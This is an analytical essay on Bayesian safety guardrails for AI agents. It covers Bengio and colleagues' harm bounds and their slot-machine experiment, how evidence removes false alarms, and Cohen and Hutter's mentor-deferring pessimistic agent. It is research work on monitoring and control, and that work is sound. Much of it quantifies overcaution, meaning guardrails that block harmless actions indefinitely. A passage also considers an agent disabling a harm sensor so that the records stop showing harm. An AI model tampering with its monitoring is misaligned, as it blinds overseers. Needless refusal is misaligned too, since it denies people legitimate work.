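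Averaging also doesn't stop improbable theories from blocking harmless answers. Suppose a theory with a weight of 1% predicts that releasing an answer will certainly cause harm, while all other theories predict a 0.01% risk. Every theory predicts a 0.01% risk from abstaining. The average risk of releasing the answer is about 1.01%, so an absolute threshold of 5% would allow it. But in log-odds, this risk exceeds the risk of abstaining by 4.6, so a system with a margin of 1 withholds the answer. In this example, the first theory would block the answer even if its weight were only 0.02%.

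If we add a theory with a weight of 10% that predicts a 60% risk of harm whether or not the system answers, the average risks rise to about 7.0% for releasing the answer and 6.0% for abstaining, and the difference falls to about 0.16. The system then releases the answer, even though the first alarming theory has the same weight and prediction as before. A theory that predicts high risk whether or not the system answers can therefore make the guardrail more lenient, because it raises the background risk against which the guardrail measures the danger of an answer.

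A worst-case guardrail could avoid this by comparing acting with refusing within each theory. For every theory in the plausible set, it would calculate how much the action adds to the risk, then use the largest increase. A theory that predicts disaster either way would show no increase, so it could neither block an action nor hide the danger that another theory predicts. Comparing the highest risk from acting with the highest risk from refusing would be less reliable. If one theory put the risk at 60% for acting and zero for refusing, and another reversed these numbers, both highest risks would be 60%, even though the theories disagree about which option is dangerous.

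### When overestimating risk is not cautious

With an absolute threshold, overestimating harm can only make a guardrail block more actions. But if the guardrail compares acting with abstaining, overestimating the harm from abstaining can make it allow more. For example, if the answer carries a 2% risk and abstaining carries a 0.01% risk, but the Predictor estimates the risk of abstaining at 1.5%, the difference shrinks from 5.3 to 0.29 and the system releases the answer. A cautious comparison would need a high estimate for acting and a low one for abstaining. If abstaining might be dangerous, however, a low estimate would hide that danger, which is the mistake the comparison was supposed to correct.

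Bengio and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by restricting their framework to settings where withholding is the conservative choice. They say the right threshold "requires separate analysis" where abstaining carries its own risk. When the guardrail judges an agent's actions, the designer must supply a conservative default action or policy. The formula could show that abstaining is worse than answering, but the framework doesn't include a method for choosing when both are dangerous, and the chemical plant would still need a safe default.

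Small increases in risk can also add up over many answers. If ten answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.29 and the increases accumulate, a 1.5% risk becomes about 22%. The paper therefore defines a second threshold for the whole system, which limits the total increase in the log-odds of harm over a deployment, compared with a system that always abstains.

Even if each answer stays within the margin, the total may exceed this limit. Bengio and colleagues treat staying within the limit as a separate condition that developers must check or assume, and suggest dividing the total allowance among the answers. With an allowance of 3 and a hundred answers, each could add 0.03, enough to raise a 1.5% risk to just under 1.55%. If the allowance is fixed, the guardrail has to be stricter the longer the system runs.

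Like the guarantee for the plausible set, the system-level threshold does not limit overcaution, because a system that always abstains meets it by definition. The paper's main theorem concerns the probability that training produces a Predictor whose guarded deployment exceeds the threshold. It does not cover human misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

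### When abstaining really is safe

Comparing the risk of acting with the risk of refusing helps most against theories that predict harm whatever the system does, because the predicted harm largely cancels out. It helps much less against theories that predict harm only if the system acts. When abstaining is safe, every alarming theory that can block an action is of the second kind, so there is almost no background risk to subtract.

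In the ten-action example, each action has a posterior average risk of harm of about 1.1%, so all ten pass an absolute threshold of 5%. If abstaining carries a 0.1% risk under every theory, each action raises the log-odds of harm by about 2.41 relative to abstaining, and a guardrail with a margin of 1 blocks all ten. A margin above 2.41 would allow them, but it would also allow an action that raises the risk of harm from 1% to 10%.

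## What happens to safety and reward when the threshold is moved?

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulation where the agent loses only reward by refusing to act. The agent plays a ten-armed slot machine, a standard test problem called a multi-armed bandit, and the machine explodes if it pays out too much. The number of explosions, or deaths, measures how safe a guardrail is, and the reward measures how useful the agent remains.

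### An exploding slot machine

At the start of each episode, the program gives every arm ten random features that the agent can see, each 0 or 1. It also draws a hidden vector of ten random zeros and ones. An arm's average payout is the number of positions where its features and the hidden vector both have a 1. Each payout is this average plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because all the arms depend on the same hidden vector, a payout from one arm is also evidence about the others.

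Each of the 1,024 possible hidden vectors is a theory. The agent starts with equal weight on all of them and applies Bayes' rule after every pull. It chooses arms at random but favours higher expected payouts, picking an arm about 2.7 times as often as one whose expected payout is 2 points lower.

An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. It ends early if a payout exceeds a fixed limit, which counts as harm, or if the guardrail blocks all ten arms. Bengio and colleagues set the limit at the expected value of the highest average payout among the ten arms, which is about 4.1. A typical arm has an average payout of 2.5.

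The best arms are therefore also the most dangerous. This design imitates cases where what a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. The table gives calculated values for an agent that pulls the same arm until the episode ends, with the limit rounded to 4.

| Arm's average payout | Risk of explosion per pull | Risk over 25 pulls | Expected total payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 3% | 25 |
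| 2 | 2.3% | 44% | 38 |
| 3 | 16% | 99% | 19 |
| 4 | 50% | almost 100% | 8 |

Moving from the first arm to the second increases both reward and deaths. Beyond that, extra risk reduces both safety and reward, because the agent dies before it can collect much.

### Four guardrails before the first pull

Bengio and colleagues compare four guardrails that block an arm when its estimated risk of explosion is above the rejection threshold C. They differ in how they estimate this risk. One takes the highest estimate from the plausible set, one uses the product rule, and one uses the posterior average. The fourth, the "cheating guardrail", has access to the hidden vector and uses the true risk, so it shows what a guardrail could do without uncertainty about the theory.

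The differences are easiest to calculate before the first pull, when all 1,024 theories have the same weight. Suppose C is 10% and the limit is 4. The cheating guardrail allows every arm with a true average payout of 2 or less, which is about 5.3 of the ten arms on average. The posterior-average guardrail allows about 3.8, because the posterior average is below 10% only for arms with at most four 1s among their features.

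With α at 1/1,024 or lower, the plausible set contains every theory. One of these is the vector of ten 1s, which predicts that each arm gives as much reward as its features allow. A typical arm has five 1s, and under this theory its risk is 84%. Only arms with at most two 1s pass, so the guardrail allows about 0.5 arms per episode on average. In 57% of episodes, it blocks all ten arms and the game ends before the first pull.

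Raising C helps less than one might expect, since at C = 40% the same guardrail would still block about 83% of arms at the start.

In the earlier example of ten actions and ten alarms, each action needed its own alarming theory. Here, one theory can block every arm.

Even when an arm passes, pulling it may not unblock the others. Suppose the only allowed arm has 1s in positions 3 and 7. Its payouts give information about only those two of the hidden vector's ten entries, so a theory with the right values there and 1s everywhere else keeps the same weight as the true theory. An arm with five 1s among the other eight positions stays at an estimated risk of 84%, however many times the agent pulls the allowed arm.

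Before the first pull, the product rule gives the same decisions as this low-α guardrail. When all the weights are equal, the theory with the largest product is the one that predicts the most harm.

### Deaths and reward

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and plotted average deaths and reward for different values of C and α. They describe the curves in words but don't give a table of values.

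| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Near zero at small C, high at C = 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | Zero at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally lower than with the cheating guardrail |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Low, even at larger C | Low |
| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average | Similar to the posterior average |
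| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent | Rises with α at first, then starts to fall at C = 10% |
| Product rule | Similar to α near 0 | Similar to α near 0 |

When α is close to zero, the guardrail rejects almost all actions. The agent rarely dies and earns little reward because it hardly plays.

When α is close to 1, the guardrail relies on one or a few theories, which are often wrong early in an episode. If the leading theory puts an arm's average payout at 2 when it is really 4, a guardrail with C = 10% allows a pull with a 50% chance of an explosion. Such mistakes initially increase the agent's reward, because the dangerous arms pay more, but at C = 10% and high α, reward starts to fall as early deaths cut episodes short. This matches the table of single arms, where expected reward peaks at an average payout of 2 and then falls.

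Intermediate values of α give roughly the same results as the posterior average, probably because a few heavily weighted theories dominate both estimates. In some settings the plausible set does worse than the average on both reward and deaths, and in others it does better on both. The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer an intermediate α to simple averaging. The main reason to use the plausible set is its guarantee, which requires a much lower α.

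The product rule is about as conservative as the plausible set is at low α. Neither condition for the product rule's guarantee holds here, because the data are not i.i.d. and two different hidden vectors can predict the same payouts for all ten arms.

Averaging looks less safe in the version of the paper published in July 2025 than in the first version. The first version reported that, at larger C, the average led to slightly more deaths and somewhat less reward than the cheating guardrail. In the later version, Bengio and colleagues report frequent deaths with the average, though there are still none when C is small.

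### A 10% risk taken 25 times

Even the cheating guardrail, which makes no errors about risk, has a high death rate at C = 10%, because C limits the risk of each pull, not of the whole episode. If every pull had a 10% risk, the chance of surviving all 25 would be 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, so Bengio and colleagues put the chance of death at about 93%.

That figure is an upper bound for the cheating guardrail. With the limit at 4, no arm has a risk between 2.3% and 16%, so the most dangerous arm that passes has a 2.3% risk of death per pull. An agent that always pulled it would die in 44% of episodes. To keep the risk of death below 5% per episode for any set of arms, C would have to be about 0.2%.

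*G-CARB* (2026), which proposes a risk budget for AI agents, proves that a run of only ten steps can exceed a 10% risk limit even if every step stays within it.

The same proposition gives a lower limit on overcaution when a guard cannot tell a harmful run from a matching harmless one. Suppose that, without a guard, harm would occur in half of all runs. To reduce that to 10%, the guard has to stop the harmless run at least 80% of the time. Changing the threshold can't lower this limit, because the guard has no evidence that separates the harmful run from the harmless one.

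In the bandit, lowering α cannot make up for a C that is too high for the length of the episode. A lower α reduces the chance of underestimating a pull's risk, but a C of 10% allows a pull with a 2.3% risk even when the estimate is perfect. Low α still keeps deaths down at C = 10% by exaggerating the risk of arms that C would otherwise allow.

### The guaranteed α and the useful α

The true theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024 in this game, so for a failure probability of δ = 5%, the guarantee holds only if α is below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.00005.

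The result can also be rearranged to give a guaranteed rate for any α. Bengio and colleagues state that the estimate is at least as high as the true risk with a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α. This lower limit reaches zero at an α of about 0.001, and larger values have no guarantee. The table compares the limit with the size of the plausible set before the first pull.

| α | Theories in the set | Chance that the true theory is in the set | Guaranteed rate |
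|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 1,024 | 100% | 95% |
| 0.0005 | 1,024 | 100% | 49% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 98% | None |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10% | None |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1% | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2% | None |

Every α with a guaranteed rate above zero includes all 1,024 theories at the start. Before the first pull, any guardrail with a guarantee therefore blocks every arm in 57% of episodes at C = 10%. With equally weighted theories, however many there are, any α that gives a guarantee includes all of them at the start, because it must be below the prior weight they share.

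Bengio and colleagues say only that "middling" values of α perform like the posterior average. If 0.1 is such a value, it is about 2,000 times too high for the guarantee at δ = 5%. At α = 0.1, the first decision also depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, which selects the ten of the 1,024 tied theories that the set contains.

If the agent's prior gave the true hidden vector a weight of one half, α could be almost as high as 0.025 for the same δ. But nobody can reliably choose such a prior without already knowing a lot about the vector.

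### How often the estimate is too high

The estimate can exceed the true risk even when the guaranteed rate is zero. To measure the actual rate, Bengio and colleagues ran another 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose arms uniformly at random. The guardrail estimated risks but blocked nothing, and explosions did not end the episode. For larger values of α, the estimate exceeded the true risk far more often than the guarantee requires.

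One reason is that the guarantee covers the whole episode, so a single underestimate in 25 steps breaks it, while the other 24 steps still count as successes in a frequency. The proof also relies on the plausible set containing the true theory, but when that theory is missing, another in the set may still predict a higher risk than it would.

This result makes a high α look safer than it is. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a high α usually leads to an underestimate. The high overall rate comes from less dangerous actions, where overestimates don't prevent deaths and may block useful pulls.

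A likely explanation is that a wrong theory tends to predict a payout too close to the average over all hidden vectors. For an arm with six 1s among its features, that average is 3. If the arm is dangerous, with a true average payout of 4, a typical wrong theory predicts about 3 and underestimates the risk as 16% instead of 50%. For a safe arm with four 1s and a true average payout of 1, a typical wrong theory predicts about 2 and overestimates the risk as 2.3% instead of 0.13%.

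An underestimate causes a wrong decision only if it falls below C. At C = 10%, the estimate of 16% still blocks the dangerous arm, but a theory that put the arm's average payout at 2 would let it through. The rate of overestimation alone is therefore a poor measure of safety. It would be better to measure how often the guardrail allows actions whose true risk is above C and how often it blocks actions whose true risk is below C.

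Random play also gives the guardrail better data than it would get in use, because the agent tries all ten arms and learns about all their features. An agent restricted to one or two arms learns much less, so its harm estimates for the blocked arms may stay too high for longer than these measurements suggest.

### What a game with 1,024 theories can show

With only 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate every posterior weight exactly, so approximation errors cannot explain the results. Bengio argues in his post that more computing power can make AI systems safer by bringing estimates closer to the true posterior. But the guardrail with a low α rejects almost everything even when the posterior is exact, so more computing power would not make it reject less.

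Other features of the game are more favourable than they would be in a real application. The true theory is always among the candidates, and its prior weight is known, so anyone can calculate the α that the guarantee requires. All the theories agree on what counts as harm. The agent does not try to mislead the guardrail.

The theories are also unusually easy to test. If two hidden vectors imply different risks for an arm, they also imply different average payouts, and the agent can often learn which vector is right from other arms that share its features. None of the theories is identical to the true one except for an added disaster. Such a theory could keep an arm blocked even after the agent had learned the entire hidden vector.

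The game is harsher than many applications in that it ties reward to danger, so a guardrail that blocks the dangerous arms also blocks the ones with the highest rewards. A cautious guardrail might reduce reward much less where the most useful action is also among the safest, provided the guardrail's theories predict that the action is safe.

For these reasons, a value of α that works well here is a poor guide to which value would work elsewhere. The right setting can vary even within one kind of system. *ExpGuard* (2026) found that a different type of threshold, used for language-model agents, had to be set separately for each benchmark.

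As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a larger version of the experiment. The closest later work, *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies a bandit in which the agent either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a task policy whose reward can be arbitrarily bad. The algorithm stays within a trusted region and commits only where the evidence has not already established harm. A guardrail with a low α, by contrast, allows an action only if there is evidence that it is safe.

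That work proves that the algorithm's average shortfall in reward per round tends towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof requires i.i.d. inputs and rewards that change only gradually between similar inputs. The second condition lets the agent draw conclusions about an input from its experience with similar ones. A disaster that depends on one particular action, with no warning from anything similar, would violate that condition.

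## How fast does overcaution shrink with data, and when does it not shrink?

Data reduces overcaution by removing alarming theories from the plausible set. If each observation helps distinguish an alarming theory from the true one, the alarming theory drops out quickly, and even a very low α delays this only a little. If no observation distinguishes them, the alarming theory can stay in the set forever.

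### How long an alarming theory survives

Suppose a guardrail observes independent trials of one action, each of which ends in harm or no harm. After each trial, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the true theory against an alarming rival by the ratio of the outcome's probability under the true theory to its probability under the rival. Each trial therefore adds the logarithm of that ratio, which can be positive or negative, to the log-odds.

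Bengio and colleagues point out that the average step equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one theory predicts data that another generates. If the true probability of harm is p and the rival predicts q, the divergence is

D = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)).

D is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise, so on average the log-odds move towards the true theory.

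The rival is certain to be out of the plausible set once its weight is less than α times the true theory's weight. The log-odds therefore have to reach ln(1/α), which takes roughly

[ln(1/α) + ln(rival's prior weight ÷ true theory's prior weight)] ÷ D

trials. The second term is zero if the two theories start level. The table gives the results for that case, with a true risk of 1%.

| Risk the rival predicts | D | Trials at α = 0.001 | Trials at α = 0.000001 |
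|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.637 | 11 | 22 |
| 20% | 0.181 | 38 | 76 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 280 | 560 |
| 2% | 0.0031 | 2,200 | 4,400 |
| 1.1% | 0.000047 | 146,000 | 291,000 |

A rival that predicts certain harm drops out at the first harmless trial.

The time in the table depends on the logarithm of α, so making α a thousand times smaller only doubles the time. Against the rival that predicts 20%, each tenfold reduction in α adds about 13 trials. An earlier example needed an α of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁷. At that value, the 20% rival would drop out after about 3,900 trials and the 2% rival after about 224,000.

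Prior odds work the same way. When a rival starts with a thousand times the weight of the true theory, ruling it out takes another 38 trials if it predicts 20%, and another 2,200 if it predicts 2%.

The rival theories that take the most data to rule out also overestimate the risk the least. If the true risk is 1%, a theory that predicts 2% blocks the action only if the rejection threshold C is between 1% and 2%. With the same true risk and α = 0.001, a rival that started with the same weight as the true theory typically remains after 100 trials only if it predicts a risk below about 10%. The limit falls to about 2.7% after 1,000 trials and about 1.4% after 10,000. At α = 0.000001, the three limits are about 16%, 3.6% and 1.6%.

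Once the estimate is close to the truth, the remaining excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trials. Bengio and colleagues cite a classical theorem that gives the same rate for smooth families of theories with continuous parameters.

These figures are averages, and the number of trials needed varies by chance. For the 20% rival, a harmless trial adds 0.21 to the log-odds against it, while a harmful one subtracts 3.0, cancelling about 14 harmless ones. At α = 0.001, the rival drops out after 33 trials if all are harmless, which happens 72% of the time. If one of those 33 is harmful and no later trial is, it takes 48. For the 2% rival, the number of trials needed has a standard deviation of about 1,000. A harmful trial soon after a rival drops out can bring it back.

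### What the calculation takes for granted

The trials themselves can cause harm. In 38 trials of an action with a 1% risk, the chance of at least one harmful outcome is about 32%. Learning that the risk is 1% rather than 2% takes 2,200 trials and causes about 22 harmful outcomes. That many may be acceptable if the harm is a dropped parcel, but not if it is an explosion.

For serious harms, most of the evidence has to come from harmless observations that the theories also disagree about. In the exploding slot machine, ordinary payouts provide such evidence because they help identify the hidden vector. Payouts have a standard deviation of 1, so D is half the squared difference between the two predicted average payouts. If a rival's prediction for an arm is off by one point, D is 0.5. At α = 0.00005, roughly the value that the guarantee required, that rival drops out after about 20 pulls of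 the arm, and an episode lasts at most 25. A rival that is off by two points drops out after about five pulls, but only if the guardrail allows them, which may help explain why the guardrail stayed so strict at low α.

Evidence also accumulates more slowly when the theories disagree only about rare situations. If the 20% rival differs from the truth in only one trial in a thousand, the average divergence is a thousand times smaller, and the 38 trials become 38,000.

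Finally, the calculation assumes that the true theory is one of the candidates. If it isn't, the posterior moves towards the candidate with the lowest divergence from the truth. Suppose the true risk is 1% and the only candidates predict 0.1% and 3%. The posterior then moves towards the 3% theory, and the bound stays three times too high no matter how much data arrives. If the candidates instead predict 0.1% and 5%, the posterior moves towards 0.1%. More data then removes the overcaution but leaves the bound at a tenth of the true risk.

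### Theories that agree on everything observed

When two theories give the same probabilities to everything the guardrail observes, D is zero and the ratio of their weights stays constant. The theory described earlier, which copies the truth but adds a disaster, is in this position until someone triggers the event that supposedly leads to the disaster. Until then, no amount of waiting can make up for a lower α.

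The ratio can also get stuck at a misleading value. In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, two theories disagree about the first observation and agree about all later ones. Suppose both start with equal weight, and the true theory gives a certain first observation a 5% chance while the rival gives it 100%. That observation occurs one time in twenty. When it does, the rival's weight rises to about 95%, and no later observation lowers it.

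If the rival also predicts serious harm from some untried action, raising α makes matters worse. Any α above about 0.048 excludes the true theory, while the rival stays in the set even at α = 1. This is because a high threshold removes theories with little weight, and the rival has nearly all the weight.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, as observations accumulate, the predictions of all the top-ranked theories their pessimistic agent consults converge to those of the true theory with probability 1. They call this result the Merging of Top Opinions lemma. It measures the disagreement between two theories by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same future event.

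The proof first shows that every theory either converges to the true theory in this sense or loses all its weight in the limit. It then shows that each theory's weight settles at some limit and that these limits add up to one, so weight cannot keep moving to new theories forever. Eventually, every theory in the top set belongs to a fixed, finite group whose members keep some weight in the limit. Each member converges, and because the group is finite, the worst member does too. The argument also works for a plausible set with a fixed α, because a theory needs at least α times the top theory's weight to enter.

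Permanent overcaution is still possible, because the lemma covers only predictions about the observations the agent actually receives. To apply the lemma to an agent, Cohen and Hutter combine each world-model with the policy the agent follows. The top world-models' predictions about what happens under that policy then converge. If neither the agent nor its mentor ever opens valve 3, the true world-model and the copy that predicts a disaster from opening it assign the same probabilities to every history that can occur. The two models therefore count as agreeing completely under the lemma, even though their predictions about opening the valve differ.

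Another lemma in the same work extends the result to policies that the agent follows some of the time. Suppose that at every step the agent is at least c times as likely to take each action as it would be under some alternative policy. If two theories disagree about the next k steps under the alternative policy, then they disagree by at least cᵏ times as much under the agent's own policy. With c = 0.1 and three steps, this guaranteed fraction is a thousandth. The agent may therefore get very little evidence about long, unfamiliar sequences of actions, and if c is zero it may get none.

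Neither lemma gives a time bound. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments as general as theirs, except bounds on errors in predicting the results of the agent's own policy.

### Harm and recorded harm

Even trying an action cannot distinguish between two theories that agree about what the guardrail will observe but disagree about whether it counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues' theories about actual and recorded harm are an example. The relative weight of the two theories stays the same as long as the recording system works.

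In this case it is good that the data cannot distinguish the theory of recorded harm from the theory of actual harm. Suppose the theory of recorded harm has nine times the prior weight of the theory of actual harm. Once the data has eliminated all the other theories, the theory of actual harm settles at a weight of 10%. If disabling a sensor has a 90% chance of causing harm under that theory, any α up to 0.1 keeps the theory in the set and puts the bound for that action at 90%. The theory of recorded harm might put the risk at zero, since a disabled sensor records nothing.

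This protection has to work the first time, because after a successful attempt the observations come from the faulty record and start to support the wrong theory.

For example, suppose the two theories start with equal odds, the sensor is off, and the theory of actual harm gives each step a 20% chance of harm. The record shows no harm, so this theory's odds fall by a fifth at each step. After 31 steps, a guardrail with α = 0.001 drops it. With α = 0.000001, this takes 62 steps. When the data is false, it removes a true alarm as quickly as a false one, and the guarantee no longer applies because the true theory is not generating the observations.

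A rule that discarded every theory ordinary data cannot test would remove many false alarms, but it would also remove the warning about tampering.

### When the guardrail blocks the evidence

The elimination times in the table apply only if someone keeps performing the action, which a guardrail with C = 5% would prevent. If the true theory and the 20% rival start with equal weight, the bound is 20%, so the guardrail blocks the action and the 38 trials needed to eliminate the rival never happen.

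A low α requires only a few extra trials when data keeps arriving, but it can also prevent the trials that would supply the data. Suppose the rival starts with a weight of 1% and the true theory has the other 99%. At α = 0.02, the guardrail excludes the rival and allows the action, and the trials then tend to reduce the rival's weight further. At α = 0.001, the guardrail includes the rival and blocks the action permanently, unless evidence comes from elsewhere. The posterior average starts at 1.19%, so a guardrail that used it would allow the action, which would produce more data.

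Bad luck can lead to the same result. Suppose α = 0.001 and the rival starts with a weight of 0.05%, below the threshold, so the guardrail allows the action. A harmful outcome in any of the first 11 trials raises the rival's weight enough to bring it into the set. The guardrail then blocks the action and collects no more evidence about it. The chance of this is about 10%, even though the true risk is 1% and the guardrail allows risks up to 5%.

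When a safe action happens to look dangerous, the guardrail blocks it, and the mistake remains because there are no more trials to correct it. The opposite mistake is less lasting, because the guardrail keeps allowing a dangerous action that looks safe at first, and later trials reveal the danger, though they cause harm in the process.

### Cautious agents that stop experimenting

Economists have studied a similar problem in decision makers who dislike ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities apply. They can model such a person as preparing for the worst probabilities within some set.

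Pourbabaee (2021), in *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, analyses a choice between a safe option with a known return and an uncertain one, such as a doctor's choice between an established treatment and a new one. In a simple two-period version, the safe option pays 1 and the uncertain option pays either 0 or 2, plus noise that may average −0.5 or +0.5. In the last period, the decision maker assumes the noise averages −0.5, so they choose the uncertain option only if they think there is more than a 75% chance that it is the kind that pays 2. If they assumed the noise averaged zero, the threshold would be 50%.

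In the full continuous-time model, the decision maker switches to the safe option when their confidence in the new one falls below a cut-off, which rises with their aversion to ambiguity. The safe option provides no information about the new one, so after switching they learn nothing that could restore their confidence. Someone who is 60% sure that a new treatment is better could therefore give it up permanently.

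Pourbabaee also adds an outside source of unambiguous information about the new option. This raises the cut-off further and can make a cautious agent less willing to experiment, presumably because experiments are less valuable when the agent can learn some of what they would show from the outside source.

Such behaviour can settle into what Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) describe as a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything the strategy reveals, but they may be wrong about strategies nobody has tried. The set of these equilibria expands as ambiguity aversion increases. Repeating one strategy removes uncertainty about its payoffs but not about the alternatives, so an agent that dislikes uncertainty has more reason to keep using it.

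*Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) qualifies this by identifying conditions under which the set of self-confirming actions does not depend on attitudes to ambiguity. But it argues that ambiguity aversion tends to discourage experimentation and makes a decision maker more likely to get stuck in a suboptimal "certainty trap". Extra caution can therefore do damage without creating new traps, by making existing ones harder to avoid.

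Anderson (2012) examines whether people undervalue information from experimenting because they dislike ambiguity. He uses the Gittins index, which is roughly the guaranteed payment per round that would be as attractive as an uncertain option, including the value of what one might learn from it. Ambiguity-averse agents have indexes below the optimal level, so they appear to undervalue this information.

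These models concern lost reward rather than blocked actions, and their decision makers weigh what an experiment might teach them. A guardrail with a fixed C doesn't factor in the value of information, so it can stop the experiments even sooner.

### The same trap without a worst case

An agent that averages over theories can also get stuck, though only with a more extreme prior. The clearest example is Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, under which the reward-maximising agent AIXI expects almost no reward if it ever deviates from a given policy.

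If AIXI's prior makes it expect punishment for deviating from a policy, more data doesn't correct its overcaution. While AIXI follows the policy, it can learn a lot about where the policy leads, but nothing about whether the environment punishes deviation. Leike and Hutter use such priors to prove that for any computable policy, however poor, some prior makes AIXI's performance almost identical to that policy's in every environment.

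AIXI has two advantages over a guardrail that takes the worst case. The punishing environment needs nearly all the weight to control AIXI's average, whereas a theory with a weight of α is enough to control the guardrail's bound. AIXI also leaves when staying becomes bad enough, because it then has little to lose, while a guardrail with an absolute threshold keeps blocking however little the agent is achieving.

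### Exploration is not a free remedy

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try actions it would otherwise avoid. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling as a way to reduce AIXI's problem. The agent draws a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights, and acts for a while as if that theory were true. The true theory's weight doesn't fall to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and gathers evidence about the actions that are best under that theory.

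Exploring less and less often may not be enough. If the agent tries a blocked action at step t with probability 1/t, the expected number of trials grows only with the logarithm of t. It would take more than ten quadrillion steps for that expected number to reach the 38 trials needed against the 20% rival.

Exploring enough to overcome overcaution can endanger the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never be sure that an option it has neglected isn't better. They show that if no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any event either happens eventually or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about.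 The agent's own destruction is one such event, so the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

If each attempt carries a fixed 1% risk of disaster, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one. A guardrail that let an agent explore until it had refuted every false alarm would also let it cause the harm that each true alarm warned of. Cohen, Catt and Hutter instead leave exploration to a mentor, whose demonstrations can supply the missing data without the agent taking the risk itself.

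## Can a mentor keep a pessimistic agent useful?

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans for the worst case, but at any step it can hand the decision to a mentor, which can be a human or another trusted policy. If the mentor opens valve 3 and nothing goes wrong, the theory that predicted a disaster loses all its weight and no longer stops the agent from opening the valve.

### How the agent decides when to ask

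Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent values a policy by its expected future reward, discounted and rescaled to the same range. At each step, it follows this procedure.

1. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across the world-models in its β set. This policy is its own plan, and the worst-case value is the pessimistic value.
2. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, with probabilities equal to their posterior weights. A mentor-model is a hypothesis about how the mentor chooses actions. The agent then calculates what the sampled mentor would earn in the sampled world.
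3. It defers to the mentor if this amount exceeds the pessimistic value plus some random positive noise, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

Suppose β is 0.99 and the agent faces the ten actions and ten alarms from earlier, but each alarm now predicts that a different action leads to zero reward forever. All ten alarms are in the agent's set, so every plan has a worst case of zero and the agent defers to the mentor. If the mentor takes action 3 and earns 0.6, Alarm 3 drops out of the set, and the agent can then repeat action 3 with a pessimistic value of 0.6.

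Suppose also that action 7 gives a reward of 0.9 and the agent thinks the mentor would probably choose it. The sampled mentor then usually earns 0.3 more than the pessimistic value. If the noise is uniform between 0 and 2, it falls below 0.3 on about 15% of steps, and the agent defers on those steps. Once the mentor has taken action 7 safely, the agent can take it too. If the mentor never takes it, Alarm 7 stays in the set and the agent keeps earning 0.6.

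The noise also limits how often the agent defers to the mentor. The gap between two values can't exceed 1, so with this noise the agent defers at most half the time, unless its pessimistic value is zero.

### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, any shortfall in the agent's expected future reward relative to the mentor's tends to zero. The agent may also do better than the mentor. The proof assumes that the true world-model and the mentor's actual policy both have positive prior weight, and that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. Because of this lower bound on rewards, the pessimistic value is zero only finitely many times.

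The guarantee compares the agent's reward with what the mentor could earn starting from the agent's current state. If the agent has driven a car into a ditch, the mentor couldn't earn much from there either, so the agent still matches the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) makes this criticism of a family of reward guarantees, in which it includes Cohen and Hutter's. A separate safety theorem covers keeping the agent out of the ditch.

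The probability of deferring also tends to zero, again with probability 1, but the agent may keep asking forever. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and about 20,000 times in the first hundred million. The theorem would also hold if the probability stayed near one half for a trillion steps before it began to fall.

Under the safety theorem, the probability that the agent itself never causes the first occurrence of an event E is at least

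1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × w).

Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and cw is the prior weight of a copy of that model with a disaster added at E. So c is smaller for events that take longer to describe. With w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.9999999. At β = 0.95, the formula gives a large negative number, so it provides no guarantee.

The theorem allows the mentor to cause E, and after that it doesn't protect against E happening again. It also covers only the action that triggers E, not earlier actions that make E likely. In an online post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen notes that "taking an action that will probably lead to E" is also an event, so the theorem can apply to it. But this event may be harder to compute than E, and the agent's world-models may not be able to detect it.

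### Why there is no timetable

Both performance results describe what happens in the limit. A finite-time guarantee would usually be a bound on regret, which is the total reward of some reference policy minus the agent's. Such a bound is useful if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, because the average loss per step then tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter point out that traps make such a slow-growing bound impossible in general environments.

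Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 per step. However the agent chooses, there is a version of the problem in which it has at least a 50% chance of picking the wrong action, so its expected regret after T steps is at least T/2.

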